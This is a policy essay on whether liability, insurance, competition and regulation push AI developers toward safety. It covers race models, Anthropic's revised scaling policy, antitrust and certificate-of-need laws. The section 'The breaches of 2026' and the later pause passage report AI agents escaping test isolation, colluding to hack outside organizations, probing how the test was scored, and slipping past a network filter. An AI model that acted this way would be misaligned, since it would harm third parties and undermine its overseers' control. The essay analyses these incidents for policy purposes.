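Liability can give a developer a reason to protect people who never buy anything from it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that a criminal will use a model to do $100 million of damage to a hospital. If a court would make the developer pay, the risk costs it an average of $2 million a year. A $500,000 safeguard that halves the risk would save it $1 million a year, so the developer would buy it even if no customer asked.

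Lawsuits over AI have already cost some companies a lot of money. EconoFact lists Anthropic's settlement, the largest ever in a copyright case, and a Florida jury's award of more than $240 million against Tesla over a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot software. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long exchanges with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI. In each case, the plaintiffs knew which company made the product they blamed.

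The hospital would have a harder time because it would have to find out which model the attacker used, then persuade a court that the developer should have prevented someone else's crime. A hospital with cyber insurance might not need to sue. Typical policies pay for unauthorized access whether the intruder is a person or a program, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts. The hospital could use the payout to repair its systems, but the developer would lose nothing unless someone sued it.

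Lawmakers could make such claims easier to win. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. A bill in Ohio would instead help developers who submit to review by a licensed verifier. Courts would presume that these developers had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would give developers a good reason to seek a review, but if verifiers were lenient, victims would have to overcome that presumption even when a developer had been careless.

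### When the harm is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it can pay. This weakens liability as an incentive for safety where the possible harm is greatest. If a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion.

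Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster. The safeguard would prevent an expected $5 billion in harm but save the developer only $500 million, so a developer that considered only its own money would not buy it.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge for the whole risk, and the developer would then save money by reducing that risk. But no insurer offers anything close to that much cover. The $300 million of cover reported for OpenAI, a figure that is disputed, would pay for only 0.03 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

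Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when an AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on a formula that estimates how risky that developer is. American states use a similar system when an insurance company fails, collecting money from the remaining insurers to pay its customers' claims.

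If there were five developers worth $100 billion each, together they could pay up to $500 billion, half of the $1 trillion loss. The responsible developer would still expect to lose $1 billion, but each of its four rivals would now also expect to lose $1 billion from the responsible developer's risk. The $2 billion safeguard would save the five companies $2.5 billion altogether, so they would gain by sharing its cost. Friedman hopes they would also share safety research, agree on audits and insure one another, as some large American law firms do. The law could exempt this cooperation from antitrust rules.

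A developer might take more risks if its rivals would help pay for any harm it caused. Friedman's answer is that the rivals would pay only after the responsible developer had lost everything it owned, so it would have no less reason to be careful than it does now. But he is reluctant to insist on this, because bankruptcy might destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a worse one buy its technology. If the rivals started paying earlier, the developer might again take more risks, and he would try to limit this by making their payments a loan.

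The formula may be a bigger problem. Friedman suggests basing it on computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue, but these mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful developer might owe more than a small, reckless one. Developers would also have to know what their rivals were doing, and even invited evaluators have struggled to see enough of what developers are doing. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would achieve little if courts rarely found developers liable, since there would be little liability to share.

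### The conservative dispute of May 2026

In the same month that the White House was considering a review of new models, American conservatives disagreed publicly about the market's role. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026) that profit-seeking companies will not reliably protect privacy, competition or children. He thinks the country waited too long to regulate social media and should not repeat the mistake. He also points out that a few companies control the best models, which makes it harder for unhappy customers to leave.

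Jon Decker of American Commitment, a free-market group, addresses a different danger in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026). He accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation to keep out smaller rivals, and argues that people can avoid a politically biased chatbot by choosing another. In the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute also opposes licensing, arguing that nobody can predict which uses of a new technology people will want. But he relies on CAISI's voluntary tests to confirm what developers claim about their models, so he does not leave safety entirely to competition.

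Decker is right that customers can punish bias, at least when they can see it. Customer pressure does not help with Thayer's example of children who become attached to a chatbot, because a child may like the chatbot that is harming them and the parents may not know. We can't learn much from either example about a cyberattack on someone who doesn't use a chatbot.

### Which harms each channel reaches

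| Harm | Buyers | Insurers | Courts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coding assistant writes faulty programs | Strong pressure, since customers notice and can switch | A few policies pay for poor performance | Little help, since contracts limit the claim |
| An agent deletes a customer's database | Some pressure, though customers may learn too late | Specialist cover, up to tens of millions of dollars | Little help, since contracts limit the claim |
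| A developer uses copyrighted books without permission | Some pressure from customers who fear lawsuits | A few specialist policies | Strong pressure, as Anthropic's settlement shows |
| A chatbot harms a child | Weak, if neither child nor parents see the harm | Weak, and exclusions may remove cover | Possible, with cases still pending |
| A developer's own agent hacks a stranger | Weak, since customers are unharmed | The victim's insurer may pay | Possible, with the developer easier to identify |
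| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | Almost none, since the attacker is the customer | The hospital's insurer may pay | Weak, since the hospital must trace the model and prove fault |
| A disaster costs more than the developer is worth | Almost none beforehand | Far too little cover | Only up to what the developer owns |

Better information would strengthen several of these channels. The standard disclosures that Tomei and colleagues recommend would help customers compare agents and insurers set prices, and records of how a model was used could help the hospital trace an attack. Better information would do much less about the largest disasters. A developer worth $100 billion loses everything whether it causes $500 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that would reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion.

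## Competing developers: the race model and the record of 2026

A developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard also has to consider its rivals. If it spends three more months testing a model and a rival doesn't, the rival may win the customers. The rival can reason the same way, so both may rush even though each would prefer that both took the three months. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) treats this as a collective action problem. Its argument assumes that money spent on safety speeds a company up less than money spent on other things. The conflict is much smaller where safety work also improves the product, as when a coding assistant stops writing faulty programs.

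### A game between two developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equally able developers compete for a prize of 10, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. A careful winner has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a fast winner has a 10 percent chance. If there is a disaster, each developer loses 20, whoever caused it, perhaps because customers leave the whole industry. For simplicity, the winner keeps the prize even after a disaster.

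Each firm expects 5 − 0.02 × 20 = 4.6 if both are careful and 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 if both are fast. If only one is fast, the chance of a disaster is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, which lowers each firm's expected payoff by 0.084 × 20 = 1.68. The fast firm then expects 8 − 1.68 = 6.32 and the careful one 2 − 1.68 = 0.32.

| A firm's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If it is careful | 4.6 | 0.32 |
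| If it is fast | 6.32 | 3 |

Being fast scores higher in both columns, so both firms are fast and each gets 3 when it could have had 4.6. The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else. For a hospital or a bank, the firms' choices have raised the chance of a disaster from 2 to 10 percent.

Now suppose a disaster costs each firm *L*. Against a careful rival, a careful firm expects 5 − 0.02*L* and a fast one expects 8 − 0.084*L*, so care is better once *L* exceeds about 47. Against a fast rival, the expected payoffs are 2 − 0.084*L* and 5 − 0.1*L*, so care is better only once *L* exceeds 187.5. The second threshold is higher because the fast rival will probably win anyway, so one firm's care reduces the chance of a disaster only from 10 to 8.4 percent.

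Between 47 and 187.5, each firm does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to change when both are careful or when both are fast. Two firms that trusted each other could therefore both be careful, while the same firms without that trust would race.

These thresholds weaken the case for relying on lawsuits to make developers careful. Even if its rival is careful, a firm competing for a $100 billion prize does best by being careful only if it would lose at least about $470 billion in a disaster, and few companies have that much to lose.

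### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which turns out well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

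If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each can work out how much safety to give up. Lowering *s* by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing, so the gain is *seε*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

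*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* raises it, because a team then gains little by cutting corners if its rivals are much better or much worse.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the chance of a disaster is:

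| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 60 percent to 20 percent. Teams' knowledge of how they compare makes things worse, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. This is awkward for release reviews, because every developer can learn from published test scores how close its rivals are.

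Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the reverse. In their model, two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate, and both risk ruin whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing, where the leader waits for safety research to catch up, is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, as in the two-firm game. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a large lead before its rival can respond.

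The two models differ on the effect of information because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic, since developers release several AI systems a year and watch each other closely. Knowing a rival's progress could still tempt a developer to rush a single launch.

### Why a firm might race and still ask for rules

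In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

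When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explains in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well try to win. In the two-firm game, if each firm loses 60 in a disaster, two fast firms each expect a prize of 5 and a loss of 6, for a total of −1. A firm that quits gets no prize and still faces the 10 percent risk from its rival, so it expects −6. Even if the rival became careful once it was alone, the firm that quit would expect −1.2.

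Ethan Bueno de Mesquita thinks that companies in this position may ask for regulation partly out of self-interest, because a rule that slowed everyone would relieve the pressure to keep up. That could help explain why Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for developers to pace frontier development while his company kept building. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also cite critics who suspect that government intervention would mostly protect established firms.

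Either motive could lead a company to ask for regulation, but the details of its proposal can help tell them apart. A firm that wants relief from the race should accept rules that bind it and its closest rivals, and have little interest in burdening start-ups, whereas a firm that wants protection would prefer costs that a start-up cannot afford. Anthropic's draft bill exempts companies with low revenue and research spending, which fits the first motive better. The bill also makes it hard for the government to stop a release, including one of Anthropic's own.

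Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers could reduce the risk in some circumstances, but a merger would also leave unhappy customers with even fewer alternatives. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make a catastrophe less likely, because they spend some of the extra on safety, so the results are not a simple case for slowing every firm down.

### Can one careful firm slow the others?

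If a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's account of the study. But in the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals slow only part of the way when one laboratory restrains itself, so the world gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

In Gan's example, three laboratories move from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1 percent. Requiring every racing laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety work, instead of 5 percent, would reduce the chance only to 53.6 percent. Gan concludes that audits like those in the White House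 Accord would not slow the race, since each company would gain as much from speed as before.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements. Gan also assumes how fast the laboratories race, then sets the strength of competition so that the model produces that speed. The finding that competition explains most of the speed therefore depends heavily on how the model was set up. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition produces the assumed speed, so the model is of little use to readers who think the danger is that small.

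### Testing the idea on people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people to race each other for money. In each round, a player moved one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

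The researchers had expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. People who generally disliked risk were not significantly more careful either. A later look at the data showed that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the fullest versions of the analysis. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in one of those versions but not in another.

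The result about copying fits the middle range of the two-firm game, where each side does best by matching the other. It still needs a new experiment designed to test it, because patterns found by searching the data after a first idea fails can be due to chance. The players also risked only their own money and couldn't hurt anyone outside the game, so the experiment can't show how much people would care about harming strangers.

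### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would stop training or deploying a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company hoped to start a "race to the top", and for a while it seemed to be succeeding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. By early 2026, eleven companies, including these two, had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI.

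On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. An executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic similarly argues in the new policy that if a careful developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

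This looks like the race model, but Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would have made these promises hard to keep even without a rival. Anthropic's tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. It might also eventually need safeguards that no single company could provide. The strictest level of protection against theft defined by the research organization RAND is "currently not possible", and companies would probably need help from the security services to reach it.

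The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. From the policy's second version onward, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour, especially since a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a costly pause. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomes the honesty, but thinks Anthropic is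 replacing firm limits with its own judgement of what is reasonable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, describes two cases in which the company would still delay a model. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The other is when competitors will, but Anthropic has strong evidence that they all have good safeguards, which it then promises to match. This is close to the strategy of a firm in the middle range of the game, which is careful if its rival is. These promises do not oblige Anthropic to wait if a rival is close behind and careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

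The promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They would not have required a delay for a less capable model that was still very good at breaking into hospital networks.

Competition probably contributed to the change, but a company has an interest in blaming its rivals for a decision that also lets it sell more. Strict rules from Congress on every developer would help test Anthropic's explanation. The explanation would look right if Anthropic then kept to its own earlier standard without complaint, but commercial ambition would be a better explanation if it still wanted exceptions.

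### The breaches of 2026

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's August report. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's technical report indicates that the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier.

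Other developers had similar trouble. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Models from Meta and Google also caused breaches.

These breaches are weak evidence of the corner-cutting that the race models predict, and would be even if every large developer had one. Competition may have made them more likely, since a company in less of a hurry might have checked more carefully that its tests were contained. But UK AISI, which has no products or competitors, also let agents act against real people and organizations that summer, so testing powerful agents safely is evidently hard even without commercial pressure.

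Better evidence would come from inside the companies. If engineers had asked for stronger containment and managers had refused because of a launch date, competition would be to blame. If nobody had thought of the weakness, the cause would be a lack of skill. Outside evaluators could look for this evidence in old messages and project plans, but OpenAI's terms do not let its embedded assessors read the company's internal messaging system.

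### Why did developers hold back?

The same companies also slowed down several times in 2026, which a simple race model does not predict. They might have done so because buyers wanted safer products, they feared new laws, their staff pressed them, or their leaders believed the danger was real. If a company feared regulation, we would expect it to be most cautious while lawmakers were paying attention, and to tell them about its caution. The best evidence that its leaders believed the danger was real would be caution that cost the company money and that nobody outside it had demanded.

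In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies had recently learned that their own agents were attacking strangers, so they needed to repair their systems whatever their motives.

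By then, the suspension of Fable 5 and Ted Lieu's shutdown bill had also made regulation a real threat. The pauses were short, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. They show that a developer will pause for a few weeks after an accident, but not that it would give up its place in the race.

OpenAI's second pause is harder to explain as routine repair. After an agent in training got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, the company stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported, and would resume training only once it was confident in new safeguards. This pause put more at risk than the August one because it had no fixed end date. Its length, and whether a rival gained from it, would be good evidence of how much OpenAI was willing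 to lose.

The limits on GPT-6 Astra seem less commercially motivated. OpenAI judged that the model had reached the "Critical" danger level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. It gave the full abilities to a small group of testers and made the public version refuse advanced requests. Customer demand explains little of this, because some honest security professionals would have paid for those abilities and the people the limits protect are mostly not customers. Fear of the government explains more, because officials had suspended Fable 5 over a much less serious weakness. Conviction would be the better explanation if OpenAI kept the limits after a rival had sold the same abilities freely and officials had lost interest.

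OpenAI also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its given limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Reuters. Ordinary competition could explain this decision. A company that uses an agent to clean up its database does not want it to access payroll records, and would blame the seller if it did. OpenAI continued the line of models, and UK AISI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. By dropping one version, OpenAI may have given up a couple of months' sales to avoid selling a faulty product.

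In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI quickly promised the same. This fits the prediction that a credible commitment by one firm can lead its rivals to make the same commitment. It also fits a public-relations contest in which neither company wanted to look less responsible while Congress was drafting laws. The companies chose the evaluators and negotiated over what they could publish, so the pledge was less demanding than it might have been. A company would show conviction more clearly by allowing a damaging report to appear just before an important launch.

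Staff pressure is the hardest of these to see from outside. It could matter a great deal, because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers who can easily leave. Anthropic's policy gives employees some means of applying pressure. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them see the unredacted reports on the risks of its models. Until July, the policy promised those reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Resignations or internal petitions shortly before a pause would suggest that employees helped bring it about, but there might be none if the company acted on staff concerns early.

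Some leaders' statements suggest that they believe in the danger. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", according to AP. In the two-firm game, someone who expected to lose everything in a disaster might be careful whatever the rival did. These leaders keep building, which suggests that they expect to win, think a rival would be worse, or doubt that their own care would change the outcome much. Either of the last two beliefs would make them more willing to accept a rule for everyone than to stop alone.

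### Antitrust law and joint restraint

Two developers could escape the race by agreeing to be careful, but an agreement between competitors to delay their products looks much like a cartel, in which firms restrict supply to raise prices. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of a lawsuit may be enough to discourage developers from working together on safety, even when their plans would be legal. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what antitrust law allows. Until that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly held that collaborations between competitors can benefit consumers.

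Developers do cooperate in some ways anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have an agreement to share safety information. Felstead would also like developers to share computing power for safety work and to agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing a test method is unlikely to raise prices. A joint pause is legally riskier because it keeps products off the market, but it would also do the most to slow a race.

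In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill to lift part of this barrier. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes an exemption that would let companies share information about AI security risks and, if they gave written notice first, agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. In both cases, safety would have to be their only purpose, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop any company that abused the exemption.

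The sponsors talked mostly about distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends an American model millions of questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper copy. The power to jointly delay releases got less attention, although it could matter more for the race. Google, several AI safety groups and the America First Policy Institute endorsed the bill.

If safety had to be the only purpose, a court might struggle to judge companies' motives. Three companies that postponed their new models by six months might prevent an attack on a power grid, but they would also keep selling their old models without having to improve them. The notice would at least let officials examine the companies' reasons beforehand, and a government tester could check whether the models were as dangerous as the companies claimed.

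Letting firms agree to be careful would also not always be enough. In the two-firm game, such an agreement would hold if each firm loses between 47 and 187.5 in a disaster, because neither gains by breaking it. At the original loss of 20, a firm that broke the agreement would raise its payoff from 4.6 to 6.32. The agreement would need a penalty of more than 1.72 to hold, and a penalty above 2.68 would make care the better choice even against a fast rival.

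Those penalties are tiny compared with the disaster losses of 47 or 187.5 needed to change the firms' behaviour without an agreement. A firm pays for a disaster only if one happens, which is rare, but it would pay the penalty every time inspectors caught it being fast. If inspectors caught only half of the fast firms, the penalty would have to double, but a modest fine with competent inspection could still influence firms more than the threat of an enormous lawsuit.

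The bill would provide neither the fine nor the inspector. It also covers only delays to deployment, so companies could postpone a launch together while each kept training its next model as fast as before.

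## Certificates of need and the two-stage test of need and provision

Independent review costs money even when developers would have been careful without it, so lawmakers need a way to decide when it is worth having. For about a century, American officials have asked companies that want to enter certain industries a related question, which is whether the public needs what they offer.

From 1938, an airline needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity from a federal board to carry passengers between states. The airline had to show that the public needed the service and that it was "fit, willing and able" to provide it, meaning it had the money, the managers and the intention to obey the rules. Railways and trucking companies faced similar requirements. Supporters of these requirements feared that too many carriers would compete until they went bankrupt or neglected maintenance.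 In the 40 years before Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, the board admitted no new trunk airlines, the large carriers on the main routes.

Officials no longer ask whether the public needs another domestic airline. They still check whether a new one is fit to operate, and the FAA separately certifies its safety. Congress could drop the question of need and keep these checks because an airline can be safe or unsafe whether or not the public needs it.

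### Certificates of need for hospitals

In many American states, a hospital that wants to open, expand or buy expensive equipment must first get a certificate of need from a state board. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and a federal law of 1974 pushed nearly every other state to follow, as Conover and Bailey recount in *Certificate of need laws* (2020). Congress repealed the federal law in 1986. More than 30 states still have some version of a certificate-of-need law, according to CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws*.

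Lawmakers hoped certificates of need would save money. Insurers often paid whatever a hospital spent, so a hospital could build a wing nobody needed and pass on the cost. Lawmakers also thought surgeons who do more operations of one kind do them better, which favours a few busy heart units over many quiet ones. Some worried that new clinics would take only the patients who could pay and leave the rest to older hospitals.

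Researchers cannot tell whether the laws worked by simply comparing states that have them with states that don't, because the states that adopted them first already tended to have more hospital beds and emptier wards. Conover and Bailey reviewed 90 articles and gave more weight to those that dealt with this problem. One such study might measure how much spending changed in a state that repealed its law, then subtract the change in states that kept theirs.

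They concluded that the laws probably made no difference to total health spending. Of the studies of deaths, nearly all about heart surgery, three found fewer deaths under the laws, three found more and five found no effect. Nine studies found that the laws improved access to care, sixteen found that they worsened it and two found no effect, though almost every study defined access differently.

Conover and Bailey then estimated the dollar value of these effects for 2008. The laws had expected costs of $3.9 billion and expected benefits of $3.6 billion, a net loss of $302 million, but they put the chance that the benefits exceeded the costs at 54 percent. The average was still a loss because the worst plausible results were further from zero than the best. Their 90 percent range ran from a net gain of about $3.6 billion to a net loss of about $6 billion.

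Their search ended in 2010. Mitchell (2025), in *Certificate‐of‐Need laws in healthcare*, covers 128 papers with more than 450 tests. Mitchell, who has worked at the free-market Mercatus Center, is much less cautious, calling the evidence that the laws fail "overwhelming" and finding that on balance they raise spending, reduce access and lower quality. The Cato Institute also opposed the laws in August 2026 after examining almost 130 studies, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *New Cato report excoriates certificate of need laws*. The two reviews probably share most of their studies, so the Cato report adds little independent support.

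Some individual results are large. Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues (2020), in *Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality*, used county data for 2012 to 2014 and found that nursing homes' health scores were 18 to 24 percent lower in states with certificate-of-need laws. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects whether a state has the law but has no other connection to nursing home quality. If it is connected in another way, the result can be wrong.

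The laws also seem to keep new facilities out. James Bailey and Eleanor Lewin found that certificates for psychiatric services reduce the number of psychiatric hospitals by 20 percent, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *CON Appendix* (2023). The Institute for Justice's *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies* lists a 1980 paper by the economist Paul Joskow that found about 6 percent fewer hospital beds and a greater chance that a hospital would turn patients away. Both organizations wrote their own summaries of the research, and both oppose the laws.

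### How existing hospitals benefit

Jay Singleton, an eye surgeon in New Bern, North Carolina, spent years equipping his clinic for operations. He could charge much less than the local hospital, according to Carolina Public Press's *Fixing NC's troubled hospital approval system* (2026). But he could not get a certificate, because the state had not found a need for more operating rooms in his county. He sued in April 2020, arguing that the rule only protected existing providers from competition. A panel of judges upheld the law in December 2025, and he appealed.

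When officials measure need by capacity, an established hospital's operating rooms count against a newcomer, whatever the hospital charges for them. Even a newcomer that wins a certificate can face a long delay. CBS News describes another North Carolina hospital that spent three years in court after winning its certificate and broke ground only in 2026. According to *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), economic theory predicts that existing providers will charge and earn more because they face less competition.

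States have been loosening their certificate-of-need laws. The Trump administration gives them a better chance of winning rural health money if they do, and Tennessee voted in April 2026 to remove most of its remaining rules over four years. Allen's *R.I.'s FY 27 budget overhauls determination of need laws* reports that Rhode Island exempted home health agencies and drug treatment centres but still reviews cardiac catheterization and organ transplants. One busy transplant unit may well do better than several quiet ones.

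An AI developer could use such a rule against competitors, as hospitals do. If officials had to find that the country needed another frontier model before allowing one, OpenAI could cite its own models as evidence that the country didn't need another.

### Norway's need clause

Norway applied the same idea to medicines. It had required approval before sale since 1928, and a 1938 revision added that a drug had to meet a need (Hobæk and Lie, *Less Is More*, 2019). From 1941, a company had to show that its drug filled a gap or did a job better than the drugs already on sale. A cheaper version of an existing drug normally counted as needed, so a low price helped a Norwegian drug company, though it had not helped Singleton. Officials usually allowed only a few brands of the same drug. In the mid-1980s, Norway had about 2,000 brands on the market, compared with 11,000 in Germany.

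The law never defined need, and Norway's health director made sure the guidelines didn't either, because a vague term let officials consider many concerns. They turned down one antibiotic for lack of need, for example, but offered to reconsider if the company lowered its price. Companies could complain, but they could not appeal the board's medical judgement. Karl Evang, who ran the health service for most of 1938 to 1972, said appeals made little sense because the board already had the country's best experts.

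The clause was most useful for antibiotics. Bacteria become resistant as people use more of a drug, so one patient's unnecessary prescription can leave another patient without a cure. During the 1970s officials rejected at least ten new cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, because they thought existing drugs would be enough if doctors used them properly. Doctors could still apply to use an unregistered drug for a particular patient.

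Norway has historically had less antibiotic resistance than most other countries. Hobæk and Lie think the clause helped, but Norway also gave doctors drug information independent of the industry and restricted some antibiotics to hospitals, so it is hard to know how much each measure contributed. Norway gave up the clause in the early 1990s, when it joined the European common market.

Antibiotic resistance is an external harm, so officials had a good reason to refuse a tenth cephalosporin regardless of how many the market could support. They had a much weaker reason to refuse a tenth brand of headache pill, because taking it would not have made it less effective for anyone else.

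### Needing a capability and needing protection from it

Officials could ask whether society needs what a new AI model can do, or whether people need protection from it. Suppose a company builds a homework chatbot no better than those already on sale. Society can do without it, but it endangers nobody, so officials have no reason to stop it. Now suppose another company builds the first model that can find unknown flaws in hospital software. Hospitals may badly need that model, but they also need protection from criminals who use it.

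Asking about protection suits AI better, mainly because nobody can list in advance what a general model will be good for. Norwegian officials judging a cephalosporin knew which infections it treated, whereas researchers were still learning how to improve GPT-3's reasoning long after its release. The tenth chatbot may also be cheaper, or better at explaining chemistry in Norwegian. Customers can learn that by using it, but they won't learn whether it also helps someone attack a hospital.

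A question about protection is also harder for an established company to exploit, because the company cannot keep a rival out by showing that it already serves the market. It could still exaggerate the rival's dangers or lobby for tests that only a large company can afford.

There is a good case for asking whether a capability is needed when its benefit is small and its danger is large. A model trained only to design viruses might help a few laboratories and be useless to everyone else. If the harm *H* in the rule for blocking a release is $1 billion and the lost benefit *B* is $1 million, a risk of 0.1 percent is enough to justify a block. A reviewer also can't assume that a profitable model brings a large benefit, because the maker of a tenth chatbot may earn most of its money by taking customers from the other nine. In the race models, a new competitor can also push everyone else to hurry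 without losing anything itself.

These reasons support weighing a model's benefits once a reviewer has found a serious danger, but they do not justify making every developer prove that the country needs its product. For the virus model, the reviewer could also copy Norway's exception and let named laboratories use the model without releasing it to the public.

### What Jayapal's charter would ask

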